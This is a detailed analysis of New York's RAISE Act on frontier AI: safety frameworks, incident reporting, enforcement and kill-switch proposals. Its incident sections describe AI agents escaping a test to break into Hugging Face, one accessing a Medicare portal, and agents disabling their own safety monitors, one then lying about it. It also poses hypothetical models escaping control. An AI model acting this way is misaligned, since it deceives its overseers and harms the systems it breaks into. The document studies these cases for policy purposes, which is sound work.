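The public list should eventually show who has registered. DIGIT has no legal duty to publish it before January 1, when section 1428 takes effect, and the section sets no date for the first version.

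### What a frontier AI framework must cover

The framework is the most demanding document in the act. It deals only with catastrophic risk, so that definition determines how much a company has to write. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must be enough to pass the act's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
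- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Information from a model doesn't count if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Lawful federal government activity doesn't count either, which could exclude military uses. A fall in share prices, however large, doesn't count as property damage.

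These limits exclude many of the harms people associate with AI. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice that killed a hundred people in a hundred separate cases, no single incident would have more than 50 victims. A company could leave that risk out of its framework, along with discrimination and deepfakes.

Within those limits, the framework must describe in detail how the company handles ten subjects:

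1. Using national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices.
2. Setting thresholds to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Reducing the risks that its assessments find.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
5. Using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
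6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new public report.
7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering.
8. Identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them.
9. Making sure, through its internal governance, that all of this actually happens.
10. Managing catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

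The list covers most of what could go wrong between training a model and releasing it, and it covers internal use particularly well. A company might use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, and a model that evades control could cause harm during that time. But the act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. For example, a company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire one for every model.

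New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, but New York requires more detail. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. It has thirty days to publish any material change, so it can apparently act on the change before anyone outside the company has seen it. For example, it could raise its limit on acceptable risk on June 1, release a model that relies on the new limit on June 2, and publish the change on June 30. The public would get some warning from the report on the new model, which must include a summary of the company's risk assessments by the day of release.

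### The report on each new model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Most companies would put this information on a product page anyway, and it reveals very little about whether the model is safe.

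The large developers' reports should be much more useful because they must also summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. Companies that already publish a system card, which describes a model and the tests done on it, can include the information there.

The duty to report publicly depends on deployment. Offering a model to a small group of customers counts as deployment, but sharing it with outside experts mainly for testing does not. A model that never leaves the company needs no public report. For those models, the public would have to rely on DIGIT, which receives confidential summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use.

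Companies also have a good deal of freedom to decide which updates count as substantial, because the act doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer explains in its framework how it decides, so an outsider can at least check whether it followed its own test. Smaller developers don't need a framework and can decide case by case.

### Redactions and misleading statements

A developer may remove information from its framework or transparency reports if necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it needs to protect, and it must keep the full version for five years.

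Some redactions are sensible, because a report that explained exactly how a model had helped testers design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. "Trade secrets" is a much looser category, and a company could use it to hide embarrassing test results. The act doesn't require the company to give DIGIT an unredacted version, so the office may see only what the public sees unless it adopts a rule requiring one.

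No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The act doesn't limit the ban to official filings, so it should also cover interviews, advertisements and social media posts.

If a chief executive said on a podcast that the company's model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, a week after reading internal tests showing that it could, the statement would very likely break the law, even if the company's published report were accurate. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also appears to cover exaggeration, such as inventing a frightening test result to make a model seem more powerful.

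## Which incidents must be reported, and who sees the reports?

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. The act defines that term narrowly, and neither of two well-known OpenAI incidents from 2026 would clearly have met the definition if the law had been in force then. Most reports will stay inside government because the act exempts them from New York's public records law.

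### What counts as a critical safety incident

The New York State Senate text lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or someone altering or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

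A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without human oversight, or evades control.

The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model's own contribution wasn't material. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data could count towards the $1 billion.

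Two of the four kinds of incident are reportable only if they result in death or bodily injury, so a company could avoid having to report the theft of its most dangerous model. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of a laboratory's strongest unreleased model, the clause on weights would not require a report until someone got hurt as a result. By then the agency might have been using its copy for a year, and it could be impossible to trace the injury to the theft.

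The clause on loss of control has the same gap. If a model escaped its developer's control and ran on rented servers for a month, the clause wouldn't apply until someone was injured, such as a patient in a hospital whose computers the model disrupted. A minor injury should be enough, because the clause requires only "bodily injury", while the definition of catastrophic risk requires "serious injury".

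The bill that passed in June 2025 was broader. Its definition of a safety incident included the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model, according to a summary in the National Law Review. These events had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but they didn't have to hurt anyone.

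The narrower definition fits poorly with the legislature's reasons for the law. In the findings at the start of S8828, lawmakers said timely reporting was essential for authorities to learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". If the office hears about a stolen model only after an injury, it has missed the period when the risk was emerging.

It's also unclear how much harm a catastrophic risk must cause before a company has to report it. Suppose a terrorist used expert help from a model to carry out a nerve agent attack that could have killed hundreds of people but killed ten. On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm passes the act's thresholds, so ten deaths wouldn't count. On a looser reading, the attack is the danger the definition describes, so any harm from it counts. The wording favors the strict reading, though the looser one better fits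 the law's purpose. DIGIT could settle this by regulation.

Only the clause on deception can apply before a model has harmed anyone. It has a fairly limited exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July case in which OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exception might not have applied. Even if it didn't, OpenAI would have had to report the case under this clause only if the agents had deceived it.

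### The deadlines

The 72-hour reporting period can start when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The act doesn't specify which applies if both happen, but it is probably the earlier one, because otherwise the "reasonable belief" trigger would have little purpose.

Suppose an engineer finds convincing evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday, and a company committee confirms the incident at 9 a.m. on Friday. The report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday if the deadline is counted from the evidence, a day before the committee decides, but would be due the following Monday if it were counted from the committee's decision. A company might argue that one engineer's knowledge isn't yet the company's knowledge, but companies would still be sensible to have a quick way to pass such evidence to their lawyers.

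DFS also gives the financial companies it regulates 72 hours to report cybersecurity incidents. The 72 hours start only once the company has determined that an incident occurred, according to Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agents. The RAISE Act gives AI companies less opportunity to delay reporting by putting off that determination.

The report can be short. DIGIT's form must include the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The act allows a company that learns more later to file an amended report, but doesn't require it.

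LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require companies to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. This leaves DIGIT without a clear way to find out what went wrong. The gap is serious for incidents involving AI agents, because an investigator would need logs of what the agent did, and a company could delete them in the ordinary course of business. DIGIT could partly fix this by regulation.

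If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority doesn't have to be DIGIT. The act doesn't make clear whether this disclosure replaces the ordinary report to DIGIT, which is due within 72 hours, so it would be safest for the developer to do both.

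A larger problem is that the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, which in most cases means that harm has already happened. If a company discovered that an escaped model was about to interfere with a city's water supply, but the model had not yet hurt anyone or deceived the company, the rule would not literally apply. Any responsible company would call the authorities anyway, but the law should have covered this case.

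Members of the public can also report incidents. DIGIT must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. An outsider would often struggle to explain why an event qualifies, because that can depend on what a model did inside a company's systems. Employees are much better placed to explain this, but the act doesn't protect them from retaliation.

A developer can instead follow an equivalent federal reporting rule if DIGIT designates one. The Attorney General can seek penalties only from large developers that fail to report, so DIGIT may have to rely on smaller developers to comply voluntarily.

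### Risks from internal use

Every three months, large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A company can follow another reasonable schedule if it requests one and DIGIT agrees. If the first period starts when the law takes effect, the first summaries will be due around the end of March 2027.

This could be the most useful information DIGIT receives, because DIGIT gets it even when nothing has gone wrong. Narayan points out that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they offer the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face case were copies of an unreleased research model.

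A company must summarize "any" assessment it has made, but the act doesn't set a minimum number of assessments or specify how to carry them out. A company must explain in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, so one that promised monthly assessments and made none would be violating its own framework. However, a company with a vague framework could send DIGIT very little.

DIGIT also receives only the company's summary of the assessment. If an assessment found that a model had tried to avoid monitoring in 2% of tests, but the summary described the risk as "low and well managed", DIGIT would have no obvious reason to ask about the 2%.

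### Two OpenAI incidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. In October, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during internal coding tasks, and one of them then falsely denied doing so, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

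The RAISE Act wasn't in force for either incident. If it had been, the four definitions would probably have applied as follows:

| Kind of incident | Medicare portal | Weakened monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights, with injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the harm was far too small | No, there was no reported harm |
| Loss of control, with injury | No, there was no reported injury | No, there was no reported injury |
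| Deception of the developer | Probably not | Arguable for one agent |

The Medicare breach was the right type of event to qualify, because a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the ways a model can create a catastrophic risk, but it was much too small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The clause on deception doesn't apply either, because it covers only deception of the developer, and the protections the agent got past belonged to the Australian government.

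OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 84 days after the access on June 18. New York's deadline wouldn't necessarily have helped. Even if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to DIGIT, not to the agency whose portal its agent had entered. DIGIT could have passed the report on to Australia, but the act wouldn't have required it to. A quick warning also helps only if its recipients act on it, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra.

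The monitoring case is harder to decide. On October 3, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. OpenAI had instructed it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it may simply have taken that instruction too far. Nothing in the published account suggests it lied to anyone, so the incident probably didn't meet the definition.

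Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, and then told a programmer that it hadn't. The lie deceived the developer, and it happened during real work rather than a test. But OpenAI could have argued that the agent didn't use deception "to subvert" the monitoring, because it lied only after removing the monitor. That argument isn't very convincing, since a false denial can keep a programmer from switching a monitor back on.

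A stronger argument against reporting is that the clause seems to apply only when a model uses deception in order to avoid oversight. OpenAI said it didn't yet know whether its agents had been overzealous in following instructions or had a tendency to evade monitoring. If the agent removed the monitor by accident and then described its work inaccurately, it made two mistakes but didn't use deception to avoid oversight. Companies often won't be able to determine an agent's purpose within 72 hours, and may never be able to.

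The incident would also have had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI did not consider these incidents its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). One agent removing one monitor during a coding task is far less serious than fifty deaths. But a model that removes its monitor and lies about it has shown two of the abilities it would need to evade human control, which is one of the three ways a catastrophe can arise under the act.

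OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the case, though a cautious company would have reported it anyway. If the definition had applied and OpenAI had known the facts on October 6, its report would have been due on October 9. OpenAI published the case voluntarily on October 20.

OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. Without deception, these would not have qualified as reportable incidents, however many there were. DIGIT might still have learned of the pattern from OpenAI's quarterly summaries, if OpenAI had assessed it as a risk and included it.

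A reasonable argument for the narrow definitions is that if companies had to report every incident in which a frontier model did something problematic, DIGIT's staff could easily miss the few that mattered. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of such incidents.

But the legislature could have limited the number of reports in another way, by requiring immediate reports of stolen weights and of break-ins to other organizations' systems, and a quarterly count of lesser events. DIGIT would then have received reports of both OpenAI cases without requiring thousands of separate filings.

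OpenAI did report the Hugging Face case to the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The institute contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. It is also wary of assuming that European law guarantees such reports, as the title suggests.

### Who may read the reports

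DIGIT must limit access to the internal-use reports to authorized staff and protect the reports from unauthorized access. Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which normally lets anyone request government records, so a journalist would have no right to see them, even years later.

The exemption for internal-use reports seems to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to reports made under section 1421, but companies send internal-use reports under section 1422. Someone could argue that these reports are therefore open to the public, but a court would probably reject this because the act also requires DIGIT to set up a confidential channel for them, and the records law separately protects trade secrets.

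DIGIT may share incident reports and summaries with "other governmental entities", but the act doesn't require it to. The act lists factors for DIGIT to consider, including how severe the incident was and whether the risk is continuing. DIGIT must consider sending reports to the Attorney General, whose new AI unit would be an obvious recipient.

Reports that DIGIT shares remain exempt from disclosure under New York's records law, but New York can't control what another state or the federal government does with its own copy. If DIGIT sent a report to a Texas agency, for example, a journalist could request it under Texas law, and DIGIT would have to rely on that law's exceptions to keep it confidential.

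The exemption also covers only requests under the records law. It doesn't stop a company from publishing its own report or give it a general right to withhold evidence in a lawsuit. A company that reported an incident to DIGIT and then told the public that nothing had happened would probably violate the ban on misleading statements.

From January 1, 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and recommend any changes it thinks the law needs. The report goes to the governor, the party leaders in both houses of the legislature, and the senior members of two technology committees. The act doesn't require DIGIT to publish the report, but the public could presumably request a copy because the records exemption doesn't cover it.

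The yearly report may not contain much about incidents. Lawmakers might not learn about a January 2027 incident until a year later, and then without the name of the company or model. Because there are only a handful of large developers, DIGIT would have to leave out a lot of detail to keep a company anonymous. If no company reports an incident in 2027, lawmakers could easily conclude that the technology is safe, even if serious events occurred that didn't meet the definitions. DIGIT can include any other information it considers relevant to safety, and it should use that power to describe such events.

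### Sharing reports between states

Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The idea depends on New York's unusual choice to put its AI office inside DFS. The platform would give states a secure channel without requiring them to pass new laws. The proposal is plausible on New York's side because the act already lets DIGIT send reports to other government bodies.

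States without a frontier AI law could benefit most. An official in Ohio has no right to demand a summary of a company's internal risks, but could receive one from DIGIT. California and Illinois could also compare what a company told each state, and might find that it had described the same model as riskier in one state than in another.

The proposal would be harder to carry out in California and Illinois, because both states put emergency agencies in charge of their AI laws, and those agencies may not use a platform built for financial regulators. The reports would also become more attractive to hackers as more agencies received them. If a report described how a model got around its safeguards, for instance, a criminal could repeat the method. New York would be wise to start with a few states that can protect the reports, and to remove technical details that the recipients don't need.

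Even if officials shared reports with each other, the public would still rely on companies to volunteer the information. The case for secrecy is strong just after an incident, because the company may not yet have fixed the weakness and is likely to be more candid if its competitors and investors can't read the report. Both reasons become much weaker with time. Once a company has fixed the problem, publishing an account of what happened would let outside researchers check whether other models have it too and help voters judge whether the law is working.

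The act doesn't distinguish between new and old reports. DIGIT could do so by regulation, for example by requiring a company to publish a short account of each incident after six months, with the same kinds of redactions the act allows in safety frameworks.

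## What can the office do itself, and what falls to the Attorney General?

DIGIT can make rules, review companies' reports, and fine a large frontier developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration. Attorney General Letitia James handles most other violations. Only she can seek penalties for an inadequate safety framework, an unreported incident or a misleading statement, and she must do so in court. Neither DIGIT nor James can penalize a smaller frontier developer under the act.

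DIGIT reports to the DFS superintendent, whom the governor appoints. Voters elect the Attorney General, Letitia James, separately, so the governor can't order her to sue a company or drop a case. She also knows the law well because her office helped draft it, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com.

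### Who can penalize what

The penalties are in sections 1427 and 1428 of the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For large frontier developers, they work as follows:

| Violation | DIGIT | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or false registration | $1,000 a day, after a hearing | Possibly a court penalty as well |
| Unpaid assessment fee | The amount owed | No specific penalty |
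| Missing or inadequate framework or transparency report | No fine | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Unreported critical safety incident | No fine | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | No fine | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Breaking its own framework | No fine | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every model before release, then releases one without outside testing. The company must summarize the extent of outside evaluators' involvement in its transparency report, so DIGIT's staff could spot the broken promise by comparing the two public documents. They could question the company and refer the case to Attorney General James, but they couldn't fine it. For that, James would have to sue and persuade a judge.

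The act doesn't expressly let DIGIT inspect a company or demand its internal documents. It also sets no specific penalty for evasive answers to the office's questions. A false answer about catastrophic risk could count as a misleading statement, which would again be a matter for James.

James may also depend on DIGIT for evidence. If DIGIT decided not to send her an incident report, her office might never learn of the incident or whether the company had reported it on time. The two offices could avoid this by agreeing that DIGIT will forward every report.

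### How DIGIT's rules could extend the penalties

Section 1429 gives DFS broad rulemaking authority, but DFS's power to enforce the act on its own is narrow. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, instead describes DFS as having "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" under the act.

However, DIGIT's rules could give the Attorney General more to enforce. Section 1427 penalizes a large developer that fails to publish or send any document required "under this article". If DIGIT adopted a rule requiring companies to explain the cause of each incident within 60 days, that explanation would probably count as one of those documents. James could then seek up to $1 million from a company that didn't send it. DIGIT could likewise require large developers to report how much computing they used to train each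 model.

A company might challenge such a rule based on the wording of section 1429, which lets the office "adopt" rules to implement the act but only "consider" additional reporting requirements. The company could argue that this wording doesn't let the office impose those requirements. A court would probably reject that argument, because an agency doesn't need statutory authority just to consider a requirement.

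New rules will also take time. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that such rules are subject to notice and comment, so DIGIT must publish a draft and let the public respond before adopting it. New York normally allows at least 60 days for comments. Section 1429 takes effect with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027, and S8828 has no clause letting the office adopt rules earlier. If DIGIT has to wait until then to propose a rule, an ordinary rule couldn't bind companies before March 2027.

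### Fines for late or false registration

DIGIT must give a company notice and a hearing before fining it. If a company registered 60 days late, it could owe:

60 × $1,000 = $60,000

For a company with $500 million in revenue, this is 0.012% of a year's revenue, or roughly what it takes in every hour. The company could stay unregistered for 1,000 days before the fine reached $1 million. The amounts are even less significant for a company with $30 billion in revenue:

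| Penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering 60 days late | $60,000 | 0.012% | 0.0002% |
| Registering a year late | $365,000 | 0.073% | 0.0012% |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0033% |
| Largest penalty for each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.01% |

A company that registers but gives false information owes $1,000 for each day it "fails to correct" it. The act doesn't specify when the count starts. Suppose a company hid one of its owners for 400 days and corrected its statement the day after DIGIT complained. The fine could be $400,000 if DIGIT counted from the original filing, but about $1,000 if it counted from the complaint.

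The text of section 1428 on the New York State Senate's website applies the daily fine only to missing statements and uncorrected information, although Davis Polk says late payment of the assessment fee can also lead to it. For unpaid fees, DIGIT can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". If this means the original debt, a company that owed $2 million and paid six months late would pay $2 million in total, without interest, but if it means a penalty on top of the debt, the company would pay $4 million. DWT describes it as recovering unpaid assessments, which seems the better reading because the section calls the daily fine a "penalty" but doesn't use that word for this amount.

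James might also sue a company that doesn't register. DIGIT's fines come "in addition to any other penalty" under the act, and she could argue that a disclosure statement is one of the documents a company must "transmit". The company could reply that the act uses a different word, "file", for disclosure statements. If James won, registering 60 days late could cost the company up to $1.06 million.

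### Penalties in court

The Attorney General's fines for a first violation have a maximum of $1 million. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, so a judge could set it at $20,000 for a minor one. DWT incorrectly writes that the fines start at $1 million.

Repeated violations could become more expensive. Suppose a large developer assessed the risks of its internal models every quarter but failed to send DIGIT any of the four summaries due in a year. If each missing summary were a separate violation, the maximum would be:

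$1 million + (3 × $3 million) = $10 million

A $10 million penalty would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. It is also the maximum the bill passed in June 2025 would have set for a first violation.

But if James sued over all four summaries at once, the company could argue that none of them was a "subsequent" violation because no court had yet found a first one. The maximum would then be $4 million. The act doesn't settle this or define what counts as one violation. A framework missing for 60 days would probably count as one, because the legislature set a daily penalty only for registration.

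### Would these sums deter a company?

The fines are probably large enough to make companies register. Filling in the form takes little effort, so few companies would break the law to avoid it. It would also be obvious if a well-known laboratory were missing from DIGIT's public list. The fines are less likely to persuade a company that badly wants to hide who owns it.

The penalties are much too small to stop a company from releasing a model early. Suppose a company's framework requires another month of safety tests, and a month of sales is worth $50 million in profit. A first penalty is at most $1 million, so if the company skipped the tests and paid the full penalty, it would still be $49 million ahead. With a one in four chance of paying, the expected penalty would be at most $250,000.

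Damage to a company's reputation could cost it far more than the penalty. Incident reports are confidential, but a lawsuit is normally public. A court finding that a company had broken its own safety framework would be hard to dismiss as a technicality, because the company wrote the framework. Banks, hospitals and government agencies might hesitate to buy its products. For a company worth $100 billion, a 1% fall in value would cost shareholders $1 billion, a thousand times the largest penalty for a first violation.

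Shareholders might also sue under securities law if the company had told them it was following its framework. But investors could just as easily ignore a small fine, and James might settle without the company admitting anything. Damage to a company's reputation is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalties, but it depends on whether James is willing to bring cases and publicize them.

Penalties for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to testing every model every month can violate its framework in more ways than one that commits to "appropriate" testing. But the act requires frameworks to be detailed and penalizes companies whose documents don't comply, so James could sue over a vague framework even if the company had followed it.

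### The gap for smaller developers

Smaller frontier developers have some duties under the act, but section 1427 lets the Attorney General seek penalties only from large ones. DIGIT's fines concern registration, and smaller developers don't have to register.

The act doesn't provide for enforcement against smaller frontier developers that mislead people about catastrophic risk. Davis Polk says this of frontier developers in general, but Section 1427 penalizes large ones for breaking either of the act's bans on misleading statements. For smaller developers, the gap also extends to incident reports and transparency reports.

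If a start-up with $300 million in revenue learns that its model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 60 people and doesn't tell DIGIT, it breaks the law but faces no penalty under the act.

James might be able to use other laws, since section 1424 leaves them in place. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General sue a business over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. That might cover a start-up that ignored its reporting duties for years, though it might not cover a single missed report. The start-up could argue that the legislature chose to penalize only large developers and that James can't use a general law to get around that.

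The Attorney General could act more easily against misleading statements, because New York already bans deceptive business practices. The FAIR Business Practices Act extended the Attorney General's power to cover unfair and abusive conduct (Orrick, 2026).

DIGIT probably couldn't extend the penalties to smaller developers by rule, because an agency generally needs the legislature's permission to create a new penalty. The legislature could extend them by deleting the word "large" from section 1427, which would give smaller developers a stronger reason to report a disaster. New York seems to have copied this limit from California, whose penalty clause also covers only large developers.

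### No private lawsuits

Section 1427 also states that the RAISE Act creates no private right of action, so individuals and companies can't sue over violations of it. If a large developer hid an incident and James decided not to sue, nobody else, including a victim's family, could seek the penalty.

People can still sue under other laws. A family could bring an ordinary negligence case against a developer whose model contributed to a death, and might try to use the company's failure to follow its own framework as evidence of carelessness. The family would have to prove that the company's conduct caused the harm, which the Attorney General wouldn't have to do when suing over a missing report.

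The ban on private lawsuits protects companies from many claims over minor paperwork errors. It also makes enforcement depend heavily on how many cases one public office has the time and expertise to pursue.

### The ASSET Unit

James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on November 17, 2026. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel for the Attorney General's Economic Justice Division, will head it.

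The unit is part of that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026). James was still hiring staff for the unit when she announced it, six weeks before the law was due to take effect. DIGIT had hired its first full-time employee only in September.

Besides enforcing the RAISE Act, ASSET will deal with privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety. It will also propose new policies and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the Attorney General's office. The laws it will help enforce cover chatbots' responses to users with suicidal thoughts, AI-generated intimate images, and AI performers in advertisements. ASSET's duties match the broad digital safety office that Hochul described in January more closely than DIGIT's do.

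The wide remit lets investigators use what they learn about AI systems in a scam case when they work on a case about a frontier model. But scams and harmful chatbots will probably produce steady complaints, while RAISE Act violations may be rare and hard to detect. Phillips will have to keep some staff reading frameworks and transparency reports even when nobody has complained about them.

### The whistleblower portal

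James had already asked AI workers for information on September 17, when her office publicized its whistleblower portal. Employees and others can use the portal to report unsafe or illegal practices confidentially or anonymously. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) described the state as "actively soliciting" complaints from employees of AI companies. The office's alert didn't name a company or an investigation.

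The RAISE Act wasn't yet in force, so the alert relied mainly on other laws. One was New York's SHIELD Act, which requires companies to take reasonable steps to protect data. The office also cited its authority over privacy, hacking and fraud, which can include violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

From January, the Attorney General's portal could help with the hardest RAISE Act cases, in which a company skips a promised test or hides a bad result. Outsiders can see that a framework is missing, but they usually can't detect these violations, while an engineer who worked on the model can. The engineer could also use DIGIT's public form, but it covers only critical safety incidents. The portal is the better choice for reporting a company that breaks its framework or makes a misleading statement, since only James can seek penalties for either.

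Anonymous reporting partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower protection. But if only four people knew about a test, for example, the company could guess who had reported it. Investigators may also find it harder to ask an anonymous source for documents or testimony. An employee who gives a name might have some protection under section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which bars employers from retaliating against workers who tell a public body about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. However, many people who build frontier models work outside New York and may have to rely on their own state's laws.

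## Can New York order a dangerous model to be shut down?

No. The RAISE Act gives no official the power to block, suspend or recall a model because it is dangerous. From January 1, 2027, New York can penalize a large frontier developer for hiding a risk or breaking its own safety framework, but the model can stay online. Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could look at AI "kill switches". A bill that two legislators introduced in October would let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a model's deployment in New York, but the legislature hasn't passed it.

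The June 2025 bill banned unsafe releases. It also let the Attorney General seek court orders, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), but the final act has only financial penalties.

Penalties under New York's new law on children's companion chatbots, which also takes effect on January 1, could include shutting down the chatbot, Levy reported. Attorney General Letitia James will therefore have clearer authority to shut down a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm than to shut down a frontier model that helps someone make a nerve agent.

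### What the registration rule can do

Section 1428 comes closest to a shutdown power. On paper, it bars a company from operating in New York unless it registers and pays the fee.

But registering is much easier than getting a license. A licensing agency can usually refuse an application or revoke a license, while the New York State Senate text has no procedure for rejecting or revoking a disclosure statement. Suppose a registered company released a model that DIGIT's staff believed could help design a pathogen. Because the company has filed its form and paid its fee, section 1428 would let it keep offering the model. An unregistered company offering the same model could file the same day and continue too.

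DIGIT could still use the form to prepare for an emergency by adding questions about whether a company can shut down each of its models, how long that would take and who has the authority to do it. A company that left the answers blank would probably not have a valid statement, but one that answered that it had no way to shut down its models could keep operating.

If a company refused to register, DIGIT could fine it $1,000 a day. James might also be able to ask a judge, under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, to order the company to stop offering its models in New York until it registered.

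James might also use section 63(12) to enforce a company's own promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that gives a beginner real help with a biological weapon, then releases one. James could ask a judge to enforce that promise, which would mean withdrawing the model.

The company would have two good responses. It could argue that lawmakers deliberately left court orders out of the final act, and that James can't use an older law to obtain them. It could also rewrite the promise, since the act lets companies change their frameworks. Using the older law would work best against a company that wanted to leave its public commitments in place while quietly ignoring them.

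### Kill switches in New York, California and Congress

Hochul raised the idea on September 21, at the news conference where she introduced DIGIT's deputy director. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes a switch that would let AI companies or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Who controls the switch matters because a company required to have one can still decide not to use it, and a government with its own authority can overrule that decision.

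Edwards calls the announcement "a significant about-face", because Hochul had weakened the RAISE Act the previous year. That fairly describes her tone, but she committed to very little. Spangler reported that the state "could also investigate" such safeguards.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has also made proposals that include kill switches, according to Spangler. In 2024, he vetoed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Bores left that requirement out when he wrote the RAISE Act the next year, Pluribus News reported. He said he had removed the most controversial provisions of Wiener's bill and hoped to win over some of its critics.

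In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could also order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*.

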